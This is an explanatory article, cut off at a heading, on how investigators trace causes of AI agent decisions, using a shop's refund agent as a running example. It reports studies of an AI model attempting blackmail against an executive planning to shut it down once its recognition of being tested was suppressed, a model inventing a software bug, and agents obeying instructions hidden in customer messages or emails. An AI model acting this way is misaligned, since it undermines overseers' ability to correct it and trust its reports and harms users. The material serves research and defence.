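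So a manager who reads many of the agent's explanations could reasonably expect to get better at predicting when it will offer credit. The evidence is weaker for a single complaint. Between 5 and 15 per cent of explanations, depending on the model, led all five of the observer models to the wrong prediction. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a vehicle continue straight and kill four men rather than swerve and kill four women, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it swerved. The stated principle fitted the first decision perfectly, and nobody could have found the problem by reading that explanation alone. (The tasks were also all choices between two answers, without tools or long runs.)

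The case for trusting the chain of thought is stronger when the model can't reach its decision without writing out the steps. Duzan and Stickland tested this by splitting a remark into a chain of facts that the model had to connect before they could affect its choice. For example, one company operates the airline, another handles its baggage, and the second has withheld overtime pay. Detection rose from 12 to 51 per cent on the everyday choices they could rewrite this way. However, Claude Sonnet and Opus needed chains of 15 links, compared with 6 for the other models, which suggests that stronger models can do more reasoning without writing it down. A simple choice, such as whether to buy a kettle with cash or credit, probably requires very little written reasoning.

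OpenAI also found that monitors that could read Astra's chain of thought did substantially better than those that could read only its actions and answers. The chain of thought is therefore useful evidence, even though it is incomplete. The agent's statement about its instructions gives the investigator a good reason to test the sentence it cites first, but she still has to delete that sentence and see what changes.

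### Reading and changing the model's internal state

Interpretability researchers look for the causes of an answer in the model's activations. One of their tools, the attribution graph, maps how a model arrived at one output on one prompt. Researchers build the graph by replacing parts of the model with a more readable approximation, whose components (called features) tend to correspond to recognisable concepts. They then calculate how much each feature contributed to later features and to the output. In the kettle example, a graph might contain a path from the instruction to the word "credit".

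Because the graph describes an approximation, researchers still have to suppress the feature in the original model and check whether the answer changes. The standard method also takes as given which earlier words the model attended to, so it might show that the instruction contributed to the answer without explaining why the model attended to it.

In July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic published *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which looks for concepts that a model is ready to put into words, whether or not it does. Their method, the Jacobian lens, measures how a small change in the activations at one layer carries through to the last:

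J = average of ∂h(last layer) / ∂h(this layer)

They average over positions in the text and 1,000 prompts. Applying *J* to the activations at a given moment, followed by the model's usual step for turning activations into words, gives a ranked list of words the model is disposed to produce, now or later. The researchers use the term "J-space" for the part of the activations that a small number of these word directions can describe.

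They then changed the contents of the J-space to test what it does. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 was asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has, "spider" appeared in the list, although the word was in neither the question nor the answer. Swapping the "spider" direction with the "ant" direction changed the answer from 8 to 6. Across 50 similar questions, such swaps produced the intended new answer 70 per cent of the time for Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54 per cent for Haiku 4.5. This is good evidence that the unspoken concept helped cause the answer.

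Another experiment shows that relying on the list alone can mislead, because a concept can appear in it without affecting the answer. The model read a passage in Spanish, and the researchers replaced the concept "Spanish" inside the model with "French". When asked for a famous author in the passage's language, the model then named Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez. When asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. "Spanish" had appeared in the list in both tasks but affected only the first answer. An instruction in a prompt can also be present without affecting the answer.

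The researchers also tested an unspoken influence on a decision. In a fictional scenario, Sonnet 4.5 could blackmail an executive who was about to shut it down, but it never did in 180 runs. They then removed directions for words such as "fake" and "fictional". The share of runs in which the model wrote that the scenario was a test fell from 71 to 3 per cent, and it attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs. Recognising the test was therefore one reason the model had not attempted blackmail before, though not the only one.

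Gurnee and colleagues came close to removing the effect of training in one experiment. They trained a model to state ethical principles if someone interrupted it and asked it to reflect. Its behaviour also improved in conversations without an interruption, and removing the related directions from the J-space largely reversed the improvement. But they knew what they had trained into the model and where to look for it, whereas the investigator would have to guess which of countless training examples made the agent reluctant to pay.

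None of these experiments explains a decision that a deployed system made for a customer. Gurnee and colleagues did apply the lens to safety audits, including one of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. In one coding session, the model failed to find a software bug, and "panic" appeared in the list just as the model decided to invent one. The timing is suggestive, but it doesn't establish that anything like panic caused the model to invent the bug.

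The lens also misses concepts that don't correspond to single entries in the model's vocabulary. According to Anthropic, the J-space plays no part in most of what a language model does, such as recalling simple facts. The paper warns that a sufficiently practised misaligned behaviour might bypass the J-space too. If training had made declining refunds that well practised, the list might contain nothing about refunds.

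The shop couldn't run these tests on a model it buys through an ordinary interface, because it receives only text, not activations. It would need the supplier's help or a model with public weights. Hugging Face's *J-Space* reproduces a small example of the method on a model with public weights.

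## Testing by replay whether an intervention changed the outcome

The shop's logs may not show whether the blocked refund caused the agent to offer store credit. An investigator could compare similar complaints where the rule did and didn't block a refund, but the rule blocks every unapproved refund above 200 and none below, so the two groups also differ in the amount at stake. If the agent offers credit more often after a block, that may be because the amounts are larger.

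Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, ran into the same difficulty with ActBench, a collection of 24,000 agent runs that tests resistance to attacks. They wanted to know which route most often delivered the hidden instructions behind agents' unsafe actions. Responses from online services accounted for 84.9 per cent of the unsafe actions they could label, but the benchmark's designers had used that route in 84.6 per cent of the labelled tasks, so the figure mostly reflected the benchmark's design rather than any tendency of agents to trust those responses too readily.

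Counterfactual replay avoids this problem with an experiment. The investigator restores a run to an earlier state, changes one thing and lets the agent continue. She also runs placebo replays, which continue from the same state with nothing changed. Deleting a sentence from the prompt, as in the kettle example, is a simple version of this test. The refund case is harder to test because the agent also acts through tools, and she has to restore their state too.

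### Restoring the run and changing one thing

She first restores the run to the moment after step 4 of the trace, when the agent had proposed a cash refund of 450 and the rule had not yet responded. For this she needs everything the model had read, the agent's memory, the contents of the order database, and the software versions and settings. She loads this into a sandbox, an isolated copy of the shop's systems where payments and messages have no effect outside.

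In the placebo replays, the rule blocks the refund and returns the same error message as before. In the counterfactual replays, she lifts the rule, and the sandbox's payment tool reports that the refund went through. In both, the agent continues until it writes its next message to the customer, and she notes whether that message offers store credit.

Before she starts, she has to decide what counts as an offer. Even after a successful refund, the agent may suggest exchanging the cash for credit, because it is instructed to favour credit. If she counted only offers of credit in place of a cash payment, lifting the rule would bring the count to zero by definition, and the experiment would be pointless.

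Changing only one thing also takes care. If the investigator replaced only the error message with "refund paid", the order database would still show no payment, and an agent that checked it would find a contradiction that could not have arisen in a real run. Pakhomov and Nijkamp distinguish the direct effect of what an agent is shown from the total effect of an event, which includes any changes the event made to the world. To measure the total effect of the block, she has to let the sandboxed payment update the database too.

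Lifting the rule also removes its message, "Refunds above 200 need staff approval." The wording may have influenced the agent as much as the failed payment did. She can test this with a third set of replays, in which the rule still blocks the refund but the message says only that the payment did not go through. If the agent offers credit much less often in these runs, the original wording caused much of the effect.

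The placebo replays are necessary because the trace records only one run. If she compared the counterfactual replays with the trace alone, a difference might come from lifting the rule, from the agent's ordinary variation, or from a mistake in restoring the state. The last two can affect the placebo replays as well. She should run the sets in mixed order, because the supplier might update the model or a classifier partway through the experiment.

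### Forty replays of the refund

Suppose she runs 20 replays of each kind, with these invented results:

| Replay | Refund rule | Runs | Runs that offer store credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Placebo | Blocks the refund | 20 | 18 |
| Counterfactual | Lifted | 20 | 5 |

The agent offers credit in 90 per cent of runs with the block and 25 per cent without it, a difference of 65 percentage points. Newcombe's method, a standard way to calculate the uncertainty in a difference between two proportions, gives a 95 per cent interval of about 35 to 81 points. The block clearly made an offer more likely, but the size of the effect is uncertain with only 20 runs of each kind. With 200 runs of each kind and the same proportions, the interval would narrow to about 57 to 71 points.

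When an agent can choose among many actions, it is often simpler to count how often two runs disagree. But identical runs disagree too, so the investigator has to subtract that background. Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *REPLAYLENS*, do this for agents that choose what to try next from a stored history of past results. They change one relationship in the history, such as which score belongs to which strategy, and make two fresh calls to the model in each condition. Their measure is

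T = D(between) − D(within)

D(between) is the average rate at which a call from one condition disagrees with a call from the other. D(within) is the average rate at which two calls from the same condition disagree. In the refund example, a placebo run and a counterfactual run would disagree 70 per cent of the time, and two runs of the same kind about 28 per cent of the time on average, so T is about 0.42. If lifting the rule had made no difference, T would be close to zero.

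In tests on hosted models, Xu and colleagues found that swapping the scores changed the models' choices, but moving each strategy together with its score to a different place in the history did not. Without the subtraction, random variation could have made the move appear to affect the choices.

### The chance that the denial was necessary

The 65 points describe the block's effect in general, but the customer's complaint concerns one run, in which the agent offered credit after a block. For that run, the investigator wants the probability of necessity, the chance that the agent would not have offered credit without the block. She can't observe this directly, but Jin Tian and Judea Pearl showed in 2000 that experimental results set limits on it.

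Imagine 100 runs from the restored state, and suppose that for each one there is a fact about what the agent would do with the block and what it would do without it. Let *a* be the number of runs in which it offers credit either way, *b* the number in which it offers credit only with the block, *c* only without the block, and *d* in neither case. The replays then give

a + b = 90

a + c = 25

a + b + c + d = 100

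From the second line, *a* is at most 25, so *b* is at least 65. Combining all three gives *d* = *a* − 15. Since *d* can't be negative, *a* is at least 15 and *b* is at most 75. So the block was necessary in 65 to 75 of the 90 runs that had both a block and an offer. Ignoring sampling error, the chance that the denial was necessary in this customer's run is between 72 and 83 per cent.

With *p₁* for the rate of offers with the block and *p₀* for the rate without it, the general formula is

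(p₁ − p₀) / p₁ ≤ probability of necessity ≤ (1 − p₀) / p₁

where a lower limit below 0 counts as 0 and an upper limit above 1 counts as 1.

The sampling error is considerable here, and more replays would reduce it. True rates of 70 and 46 per cent would each be compatible with the results of 20 runs, and would reduce the lower limit to 34 per cent. But more replays would not close the gap between the limits of 72 and 83 per cent, because they would not show which runs would have had the same outcome under both conditions.

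An investigator could get an exact answer by assuming that the block never prevents an offer of credit, which makes *c* zero and the answer 72 per cent. That assumption is doubtful for the shop's agent. After a block, the agent might ask staff for approval and never mention credit, although it would have suggested an exchange if the refund had gone through.

Using the same random seed for a placebo run and a counterfactual run doesn't establish whether the intervention changed the outcome either. Once the agent reads a different message, the sampler applies the same random numbers to different probabilities, and how the two runs correspond depends partly on the sampling software's implementation details.

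A block can raise the chance of an offer and still probably be unnecessary in a particular case. In the earlier but-for example, the offer rate was 90 per cent with the block and 60 per cent without it. Those rates would put the probability that the block was necessary between 33 and 44 per cent, so this customer would more likely than not have received the offer anyway.

### Finding the step that mattered

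The investigator already suspected the refund rule. When nobody knows which step to suspect, she can replay the run from each step in turn. Shah (2026), in *Causal Agent Replay*, describes an open-source tool for this. It represents a run as

τ = [s₀, (a₁, o₁), (a₂, o₂), …, (aₙ, oₙ), y]

The starting state is *s₀*. At each step *k*, the agent decides from a state *s_k*, which contains its instructions, the tool descriptions and the full history so far. Its action *a_k* is a random draw from the model's possible actions in that state, and the tool returns the result *o_k*. The outcome *y* is a score from 0 to 1, calculated by a user-supplied function.

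The tool can change a run at any step in five ways:

- draw the agent's action again, without changing anything else;
- force a particular action, such as asking staff for approval;
- replace a tool's result, such as the error message after the blocked refund;
- edit the history the agent reads, for instance by deleting the instruction about store credit;
- switch to a different model from that step onward.

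The software then lets the agent decide everything that follows. The refund rule has no place of its own in this model, so lifting it amounts to replacing a tool's result. (The last operation has the name "do_policy", but "policy" there means the model that chooses the actions, not a written rule.)

Shah uses the first operation, a placebo replay from a chosen step, to locate the cause of a failure. His example is a support agent that receives a customer message with a hidden instruction to ignore its rules and issue a full refund. The agent looks up the order, decides to refund, issues the refund and writes a confirmation. To test a step, the tool keeps everything before it as it happened, samples that step's action again and runs the agent forward many times. If the bad outcome keeps happening, deciding again at that step would not have helped.

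However, redrawing one action also means redrawing every later one. Suppose the agent decides to refund in half of all redraws. Redrawing the decision then halves the rate of bad outcomes. Redrawing the harmless lookup before it has the same effect, because the agent has to make the decision again afterwards, so the lookup and the decision appear equally responsible. Redrawing the call that issues the refund changes almost nothing.

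Shah's solution is a point-of-commitment rule, which identifies the cause as the latest step whose effect has a confidence interval that excludes zero. In the example, that step is the decision to refund, the last point where deciding again could still have saved the run. The rule answers the question of where the outcome became inevitable, one of the two that Mahale separated.

The step the rule selects depends partly on how many times the investigator runs each replay. With few runs, the interval for a late step may include zero even though the step had a real effect, and the rule will then select an earlier step. Testing many steps creates the opposite risk, because at the 95 per cent level about one irrelevant step in 20 will appear to have an effect by chance. If that step comes late in the run, the rule will select it instead of the correct one.

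Redrawing actions also can't detect the influence of a fixed rule. The refund rule would block an unapproved payment of 450 every time, so there is nothing to redraw. An investigator who only redraws actions might examine all the agent's decisions without ever testing the rule that shaped them. To test the rule, she has to deliberately replace its result.

### Dividing credit between two steps

Some failures happen only when two steps both go wrong. Each step seems fully responsible if the investigator assumes that the other has already gone wrong, but may seem almost irrelevant if she lets the other vary. Shah divides the responsibility with the Shapley value, a method from game theory for sharing a joint result. It adds the steps in every possible order and averages how much each one changes the outcome when it is added.

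His test is an artificial three-step run that ends badly only if two particular steps both go wrong. The third step is irrelevant. He gives the true total effect as 1 − *q*² = 0.91, which makes *q* = 0.3, and the numbers work out if *q* is the chance that a step goes wrong when the tool redraws it. Keeping a step as it happened means that it has gone wrong for certain:

| Steps kept as they happened | Chance of a bad outcome |
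|---|---|
| Neither | 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09 |
| The first only | 0.30 |
| The second only | 0.30 |
| Both | 1.00 |

Adding the first step before the second raises the chance of a bad outcome by 0.21, from 0.09 to 0.30. Adding it after the second raises the chance by 0.70. The average of these increases is 0.455, and by symmetry the second step has the same average, so together the two steps account for the full increase of 0.91. The tool estimated 0.44 and 0.45 for these steps and almost zero for the third, for a total of 0.909.

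Redrawing one step at a time gives a misleading total on the same run. Redrawing the first step also redraws the second, which lowers the probability of the bad outcome by 0.91. Redrawing only the second lowers it by 0.70. The two effects add up to 1.61, but there is only 0.91 to explain.

The Shapley value also assigns credit where safeguards overlap and the but-for test fails. If the refund rule and the fraud classifier would each have stopped the payment alone, each has a Shapley value of one half. That half is a convention for dividing credit, not a 50 per cent probability that the rule changed the outcome.

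Calculating the value exactly soon becomes impractical. A run with ten steps has 1,024 possible combinations of steps to keep, and 20 replays of each would take 20,480 runs. Shah's tool instead samples random orders within a fixed budget. If a combination comes up again, the tool runs new replays, because reusing the stored figure would make the estimates look more certain than they are.

Both methods passed their tests, but the tests used small artificial runs whose causes Shah had planted, and the demonstrations used mock tools. He argues convincingly that any attribution method should first pass tests on cases with known answers. Passing shows that the calculations work when the run fits the model, but not how often the tool finds the right step in a long run by a deployed agent, where restoring the state is difficult.

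### Why a model can vary at temperature 0

Placebo replays on hosted models often differ even with the temperature set to 0, so the repetitions are still needed. In theory the replays should be identical, because at that setting the model always takes the most probable next token (a word or piece of a word).

Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) explains why replaying the same input can produce a different output. Computers store most numbers with limited precision, so the order in which they add them can change the result. For example, a computer may calculate 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) as 0.1 but (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ as 0, because rounding removes the 0.1.

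According to Thinking Machines Lab, the same request can get different answers depending on how many other people are using the service at that moment. Servers process requests from many customers together in batches, and the small programs that do the arithmetic, called kernels, add numbers in an order that depends on the size of the batch. Many people had blamed the variation on parallel parts of the chip finishing in an unpredictable order, but the lab says that a server processing exactly the same set of requests will normally return exactly the same output.

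Most of these rounding differences have no visible effect, but when two tokens are almost equally probable, a tiny difference can change which one the model picks. Thinking Machines Lab asked a Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0, and received 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. They then diverged on Feynman's birthplace, with 992 giving "Queens, New York" and 8 giving "New York City". In an agent, a similar difference could change whether it calls a tool.

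Batch-invariant kernels fix this by adding numbers in the same order whatever the size of the batch. With them, all 1,000 answers were identical. The kernels were slower in a separate test with a smaller model, where 1,000 requests took 26 seconds on the standard software, 55 seconds with the first deterministic version and 42 seconds with an improved one.

vLLM and SGLang, two widely used programs for running language models, have since added deterministic modes. Qin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Vosti*, tested whether these modes produce exactly the same scores for possible next tokens when the server processes the same text in different ways. One of their tests is especially relevant to replay. When an agent first writes a passage, the model computes it one token at a time. When an investigator restores the run, the model may read the same passage all at once. They compared the scores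 from both procedures at 384 positions.

| Deterministic mode | Llama 3.1 8B: exact matches | Gemma 3 4B: exact matches |
|---|---|---|
| vLLM, FlashAttention 3 | 384 of 384 | 5 of 384 |
| vLLM, Triton | 384 of 384 | 192 of 384 |
| SGLang, FlashAttention 3 | 384 of 384 | 5 of 384 |
| SGLang, Triton | 3 of 384 | 3 of 384 |

FlashAttention 3 and Triton are alternative implementations of one part of the calculation. A deterministic mode that repeats perfectly with one model may not do so with another. Qin and colleagues compared scores down to the last bit, so many of the mismatches may not have changed the chosen token. They also built their own system, Vosti, which passed all 5,488 of their comparisons across seven models, and they proved formally, under stated assumptions, that it is deterministic. Vosti was faster than vLLM's deterministic modes but slower than SGLang's, and slower than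 both programs' ordinary modes.

Speed is probably the main obstacle to wider use. *LLM-42* (2026) reports that a single request for deterministic output can force a whole batch onto the slower batch-invariant kernels, which cut tokens per second by 56 per cent in its example. *CoRun* (2026) instead pads batches to a fixed shape. It can then avoid special kernels for most operations, because most ordinary kernels treat a token the same way wherever it sits in a batch of a given shape. Both papers propose alternatives to batch-invariant kernels, so their comparisons may overstate how slow those kernels are.

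With deterministic inference at temperature 0, the shop would need only two replays, one placebo and one counterfactual, to show whether lifting the rule changed the agent's response to this exact input. But a slightly different complaint might produce the opposite result, so the investigator would learn little about the rule's usual effect. The shop would also have had to use a deterministic mode on the day of the complaint. If the original run took place on an ordinary shared server, a deterministic replay will give the same result every time but may still differ from the original.

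### Identical snapshots and replay certificates

The model is only one source of variation. Pakhomov and Nijkamp removed it by replacing the agent with a fixed program that retried failed tool calls, and restored runs still differed from the live run. Their test environment made tools fail at random. At 24 points, they saved a snapshot, restored it and compared the continuation with that of the live run. A cryptographic hash, which would change if anything in the snapshot changed, confirmed that each restored snapshot was identical to the saved one.

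The restored run diverged from the live one in 9 of the 24 cases when tools failed 5 per cent of the time, and in 20 of 24 when they failed 20 per cent of the time. The runs diverged because the snapshot didn't include the program's position in its stream of random numbers. The restored run started the stream from the beginning, while the live run had already used some of the numbers. When the researchers also saved and restored the position, the restored run matched the live one in all 24 cases at both failure rates.

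Five copies restored from the same snapshot also agreed with one another in all 24 cases, even when every copy differed from the live run. The shop's 20 placebo replays could therefore closely resemble one another without resembling what happened to the customer, because all of them might lack the same piece of the original state.

The task's final result was the same in every case because the program retried until it succeeded. An investigator who compared only final results would have wrongly concluded that the replays were perfect. The experiment doesn't show whether such differences would change the behaviour of an agent with a real model, which might respond to a failed tool by giving up or trying something else.

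Pakhomov and Nijkamp found a different fault in a second environment, AppWorld. When they restored its databases by copying files, the software kept using old copies in memory. It reported no error, and only a direct check of the restored contents revealed the problem.

They therefore propose that anyone who draws conclusions from replays should publish a replay certificate, which is a measured rate of agreement between restored runs and a separate, unedited reference run. The reference can be the live run or one rebuilt by repeating all the recorded steps from the beginning. The investigator chooses the required rate of agreement in advance and checks that the test would detect a difference if there were one.

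The kind of certificate needed depends on the claim. A claim about what would have happened in one exact run requires the same random events in both runs, and each restored run must match the reference step by step. A claim about how often an outcome occurs requires only that the restored and reference runs have sufficiently similar rates of that outcome.

The shop would probably need the second kind, because an exact certificate may not be available from an outside supplier. When Pakhomov and Nijkamp sent a hosted model exact copies of earlier requests with the same seeds, none of the four pairs of answers matched, while a system they controlled reproduced all 34 calls. The hosted sample is tiny, though, and the temperature was 1.

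To obtain a certificate, the shop could run practice complaints in its sandbox, letting half continue uninterrupted and restoring the other half from snapshots. Suppose the shop tolerates a difference of up to 10 points, and 88 of 100 uninterrupted runs and 86 of 100 restored runs offer store credit. The difference is 2 points, but its 95 per cent interval runs from about −8 to 12, which extends past the limit, so 100 runs of each kind are too few. With 200 of each and the same proportions, the interval would fit within the limit. A restoration error within that limit could not account for the 65-point effect in the refund example, but it might easily account for an effect of 8 points.

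Pakhomov and Nijkamp say that neither of their own measurements meets their proposed standard, and that none of the earlier replay methods they examined reports such a certificate. They consider Causal Agent Replay the closest to what they recommend because it is designed to report how often replayed actions match the originals, but Shah's paper doesn't give a figure.

### What a replay cannot restore

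A replay in a sandbox can only imitate actions that have lasting effects outside it. The shop can't send the customer another 20 messages to see how she replies. The investigator can stop each run at the agent's first message, as in the refund example, or have another model play the customer. Using another model lets the run continue, but the results then depend partly on how well that model imitates her.

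*Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories* (Liu and Li, 2026), a survey of research on agents' costs and results, lists hidden state, irreversible operations and changes in external services as limits on replay. The text of a run is not enough to reconstruct them. If the agent had searched the web for the price of a replacement part, the same search a month later might return a different price. The investigator can avoid this by supplying the stored result, but only while the agent makes the same searches. If lifting the rule leads the agent to look up something new, the shop has no stored result for it. In Pakhomov and Nijkamp's test with the hosted model, 52 of 56 regenerated calls had left the original path.

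The supplier may also have retired the model version that handled the complaint, in which case a replay with its successor tests a different agent. The successor may offer credit at the same rate, but the investigator cannot confirm this without the old model. A shop that runs a model with public weights can keep a copy, but one that relies on a supplier has to run its replays while the version is still available, possibly before anyone has complained.

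Cost also limits how many questions the investigator can ask. Testing the rule, the wording of its message and the instruction about store credit would take 80 replays if each had 20 and all three shared another 20 placebo replays. That is cheap for a short refund conversation, but for an agent that works for hours and uses paid services, it could cost far more than the disputed decision was worth.

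### Running the test before an action takes effect

Software can avoid some of these limits by running the test during the original run, while the model, the tools' results and the rest of the state are still available. *AgentSentry* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) does this to defend agents against instructions that attackers hide in emails, web pages and other outside material.

Each time a tool returns a result, AgentSentry saves the state and holds the agent's next action. It then compares the actions the agent proposes under up to four conditions. Two keep the user's request, one with the tool's result unchanged and one with the passages that look like instructions removed. The other two use the same two versions of the result but replace the request with a fixed question about whether the result is an attempt to control the agent. The replays reuse stored tool results, and none of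 the proposed actions takes effect.

If the agent proposes to forward the user's emails when the suspicious passage is present, but not when it is removed, the proposal depended on that passage. If the other comparison supports the same conclusion, AgentSentry removes the passage and lets the agent continue the task. It can also intervene when the influence builds up over several steps.

In a standard test with three models, none of the 949 attacks on each model succeeded. The defence wrongly intervened in 2 to 5 per cent of harmless tasks. In a harder test with longer tasks, 11 of 96 attacks succeeded. The defence could also miss false information that didn't look like an instruction, such as a wrong address in a contact record. The models included GPT-4o and GPT-3.5-turbo, which are now old.

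The reported configuration runs each condition only once. That is enough if the model always gives the same answer to the same input, but with a hosted model a proposal might disappear by chance. With the tests, harmless tasks on one of the models took 38 seconds on average instead of 17 and used about two and a half times as many tokens. Zhang and colleagues compare AgentSentry with MELON and AttriGuard, which also rerun the agent during a task. AttriGuard took slightly longer than AgentSentry on tasks under attack.

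These methods test the influence of outside text, but a shop could also apply them to its own rules. Whenever the refund rule blocked a payment, the software could run a few dry continuations with the rule lifted and a few with it in force, and store the results with the decision record. Blocks are much rarer than ordinary actions, so the extra computation might be acceptable, and the replays can run after the agent has replied, so they need not delay the customer. A month later, the investigator would have evidence of what the block had changed, even if the supplier had withdrawn the model.

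## How well people and models find causes in a record

The refund trace has ten rows, so the investigator can read it in a few minutes. Longer tasks leave dozens of steps, each with pages of input, and readers may miss the cause of a failure even when the record contains it. Since 2025, researchers have measured how often readers find the cause, usually with language models as the readers because reading logs by hand is slow.

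### Who&When

*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) set the task that most later work follows. Its dataset, Who&When, contains 184 logs of runs in which a team of agents failed to answer a question. The task is to name the agent responsible and the decisive step. A mistake is decisive if correcting it would have turned the failure into a success, and if several mistakes qualify, the earliest one counts. This is a form of the but-for test, though three experts assigned the labels by reading the logs, without replaying the runs.

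They tried three ways of having a model read a log:

- All at once: the model reads the whole log and names an agent and a step.
- Step by step: the model reads one step at a time and stops at the first one it judges to be the mistake.
- Binary search: the model decides which half of the log contains the mistake, then reads only that half, and repeats this until one step remains.

At best, the methods identified the agent 53.5 per cent of the time and the step 14.2 per cent of the time. On the longer logs, from a hand-built team of agents called Magentic-One, no method found the step more than 8.8 per cent of the time.

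Newer models do much better. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested five recent commercial models on the same task. The models found the step in 43 to 52 per cent of the shorter logs and 25 to 39 per cent of the Magentic-One logs. The percentages suggest that the two test sets had only 63 and 28 runs, so Claude Opus 4.8's lead over Opus 5 on the Magentic-One logs would be a single run.

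Zheng and colleagues also trained probes to find the step from the activations of seven small open models. Qwen 7B named the right step in 11 to 14 per cent of the shorter logs, depending on the prompt, while a probe on its activations did so in 48 per cent. Zheng and colleagues conclude that the models encode information about the failure that their answers omit. But the probes were trained on labelled examples and the prompted models were not, so some of the gap may come from the probes learning the experts' labelling habits.

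*Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Liao, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) claims the best step accuracy to date on Who&When. Its method traces how an error spreads from step to step. Then, without rerunning anything, it asks a model whether correcting a suspected step would have made the run succeed. On the 58 Magentic-One logs, the method beat the previous best by 3.45 percentage points, a difference of two runs.

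### Full traces and partial traces

The Who&When logs contain what each agent wrote but not everything it had read. According to Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, developers can't reliably find the cause from such logs in at least 21 per cent of the 184 cases. Their own benchmark, TraceElephant, has 220 failures from three agent systems. Each trace includes the full input to every step, along with metadata such as the agents' configuration and the system's design. They then removed parts of the trace to see how much a reader's accuracy fell:

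| What the model could read | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| Full trace | 66% | 30% |
| Without metadata | 57% | 23% |
| Without inputs | 56% | 19% |
| Without metadata or inputs | 54% | 17% |

The paper reports a 76 per cent gain in step accuracy, which is the relative increase from 17 to 30 per cent. In these tests, the older GPT-4o read the record using a program that let it look up individual steps. It also had the correct answer to the task or the test results. When it could also rerun the system from a suspected step, its accuracy rose to 33 per cent.

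A fuller record helps considerably, but this reader still chose the wrong step in about seven of ten full traces. It did better at naming the agent, which is easier. *VERSE* (2026), a paper on automatically improving the software around agents, similarly reports that reading a trace identifies the kind of failure far more reliably than the failing step.

Early mistakes were especially hard to find in Magentic-One's runs. The reader found 52 per cent of the mistakes in the last third of a run, 19 per cent in the middle third and 8 per cent in the first. Chen and colleagues suggest that a bad plan may have no visible effect until much later, when something built on it fails.

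### How people label traces

All these accuracies measure how often a model's answer matches a label that people chose. The three experts who labelled the Who&When logs spent 30.9, 30.2 and 23.2 hours, or about 27 minutes of expert time per log. When an agent had searched the web, the experts sometimes had to visit the same pages to find out whether the information was missing or the agent had overlooked it. Each expert was unsure about 15 to 30 per cent of their labels.

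TraceElephant also used three annotators, each with at least a year's experience of building and debugging such systems. Chen and colleagues used Krippendorff's alpha to measure how well the annotators agreed before any discussion. Alpha is 0 for the agreement expected by chance and 1 for perfect agreement, and it was 0.72 for the agent and 0.64 for the step. The paper reports that the annotators divided the traces among themselves, but not how many traces more than one of them labelled, so it is unclear how much data these figures are based on.

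These experts were building datasets, so they could discuss uncertain cases until everyone agreed, whereas an investigator with a customer waiting might have to decide alone. Their accuracy can't be calculated, because the label they agreed on counts as correct by definition. The hours they spent and their disagreements suggest that finding a cause can be difficult even for specialists with a complete trace.

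Some disagreement comes from what "decisive" means. Suppose the shop's pricing agent reports a wrong price and a checking agent fails to catch it. Under the Who&When definition, the pricing agent's step is decisive because it is the earliest mistake whose correction would have made the run succeed. Under TraceElephant's, the checking agent's step is decisive because, until then, an agent responsible for correcting the mistake still could have done so. A reader who gave one benchmark's answer on the other would score zero. Mahale draws a similar distinction between the step that made the difference and the point where the outcome became inevitable.

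### High scores without reading

A rule that always names the last step as the cause of a failure can score very well without using the contents of the record. In *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, Naagarajan and Streif (2026) tested this rule on three sets of failed runs by agents that served simulated airline and retail customers. It was right 67, 88 and 96 per cent of the time, and no method they tried beat it on those sets.

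The last-step rule does so well because of how the failures were labelled. In most of these runs, the agent gave up, often by passing the customer to a member of staff, and never did anything that made success impossible. Such a run has no decisive step in the strict sense, so the label marks where the agent gave up, usually at the end. In a larger set of 596 failures, replay confirmed a decisive step in only 66 (11.1 per cent). On failures with a confirmed step, the rule was barely better than chance.

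Naagarajan and Streif therefore recommend reporting a method's lift:

L = accuracy of the method − accuracy of the best rule that uses only position

On the set where the last-step rule scores 96 per cent, a method with 90 per cent accuracy would have a lift of −6 points. Position rules are much less effective on Who&When, where the best one scores 12 per cent on the Magentic-One logs and 16 per cent on the others. The original best result on the Magentic-One logs, 8.8 per cent, was therefore worse than always naming the last step. The best published scores that Naagarajan and Streif cite are 28 and 52 per cent, for lifts of about 16 and 36 points, so those systems do use information in the logs beyond the position of a step.

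One of their tests supports the idea that readers often define a cause differently from the people who labelled the data. They told a Mistral model that when an agent gives up, the step where it gives up is the decisive one. The model's accuracy rose from 41 to 85 per cent on one set and from 5 to 31 per cent on another. Before that, it had apparently followed many of the runs well enough but had blamed an earlier step.

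The same model did poorly at the more basic task of telling whether a run had failed. It labelled 99 per cent of 660 runs as failures, although 64 had succeeded. Success depended on the final state of a database, and a successful run could end with the same polite handover as a failed one. A detector that used the agent's activations did better. But if 5 per cent of all runs failed and the detector wrongly flagged 10 per cent of successful runs, only a quarter of its alerts would be for real failures.

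Position is only one possible shortcut. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (Xu and Gao, 2026) examined three newer benchmarks, including Who&When Pro. The designers of Who&When Pro insert an error into a run and ask readers to find it. For one of the benchmark's agents, a simple classifier that read the words of each step in isolation found the inserted error in all 311 runs, while GPT-4.1 found it in 59 per cent. In all but one of those runs, the agent's written reasoning also stopped right after the inserted error.

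Models trained on these labels scored almost 100 per cent. Xu and Gao then added plausible reasoning to the later steps without moving the error. The trained models lost between 31 and 99 points, while models without that training lost at most 9. A company that buys a specialised model for reading logs because of its benchmark score could therefore find that it fails on the company's own logs.

General-purpose models do better than classifiers on natural failures, which nobody planted. On the AFTraj benchmark, GPT-4.1 and a classifier that read one turn at a time each found 82 of 163 errors. On the 55 natural failures, GPT-4.1 found 55 per cent and the classifier 20 per cent.

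### ReplayRCA

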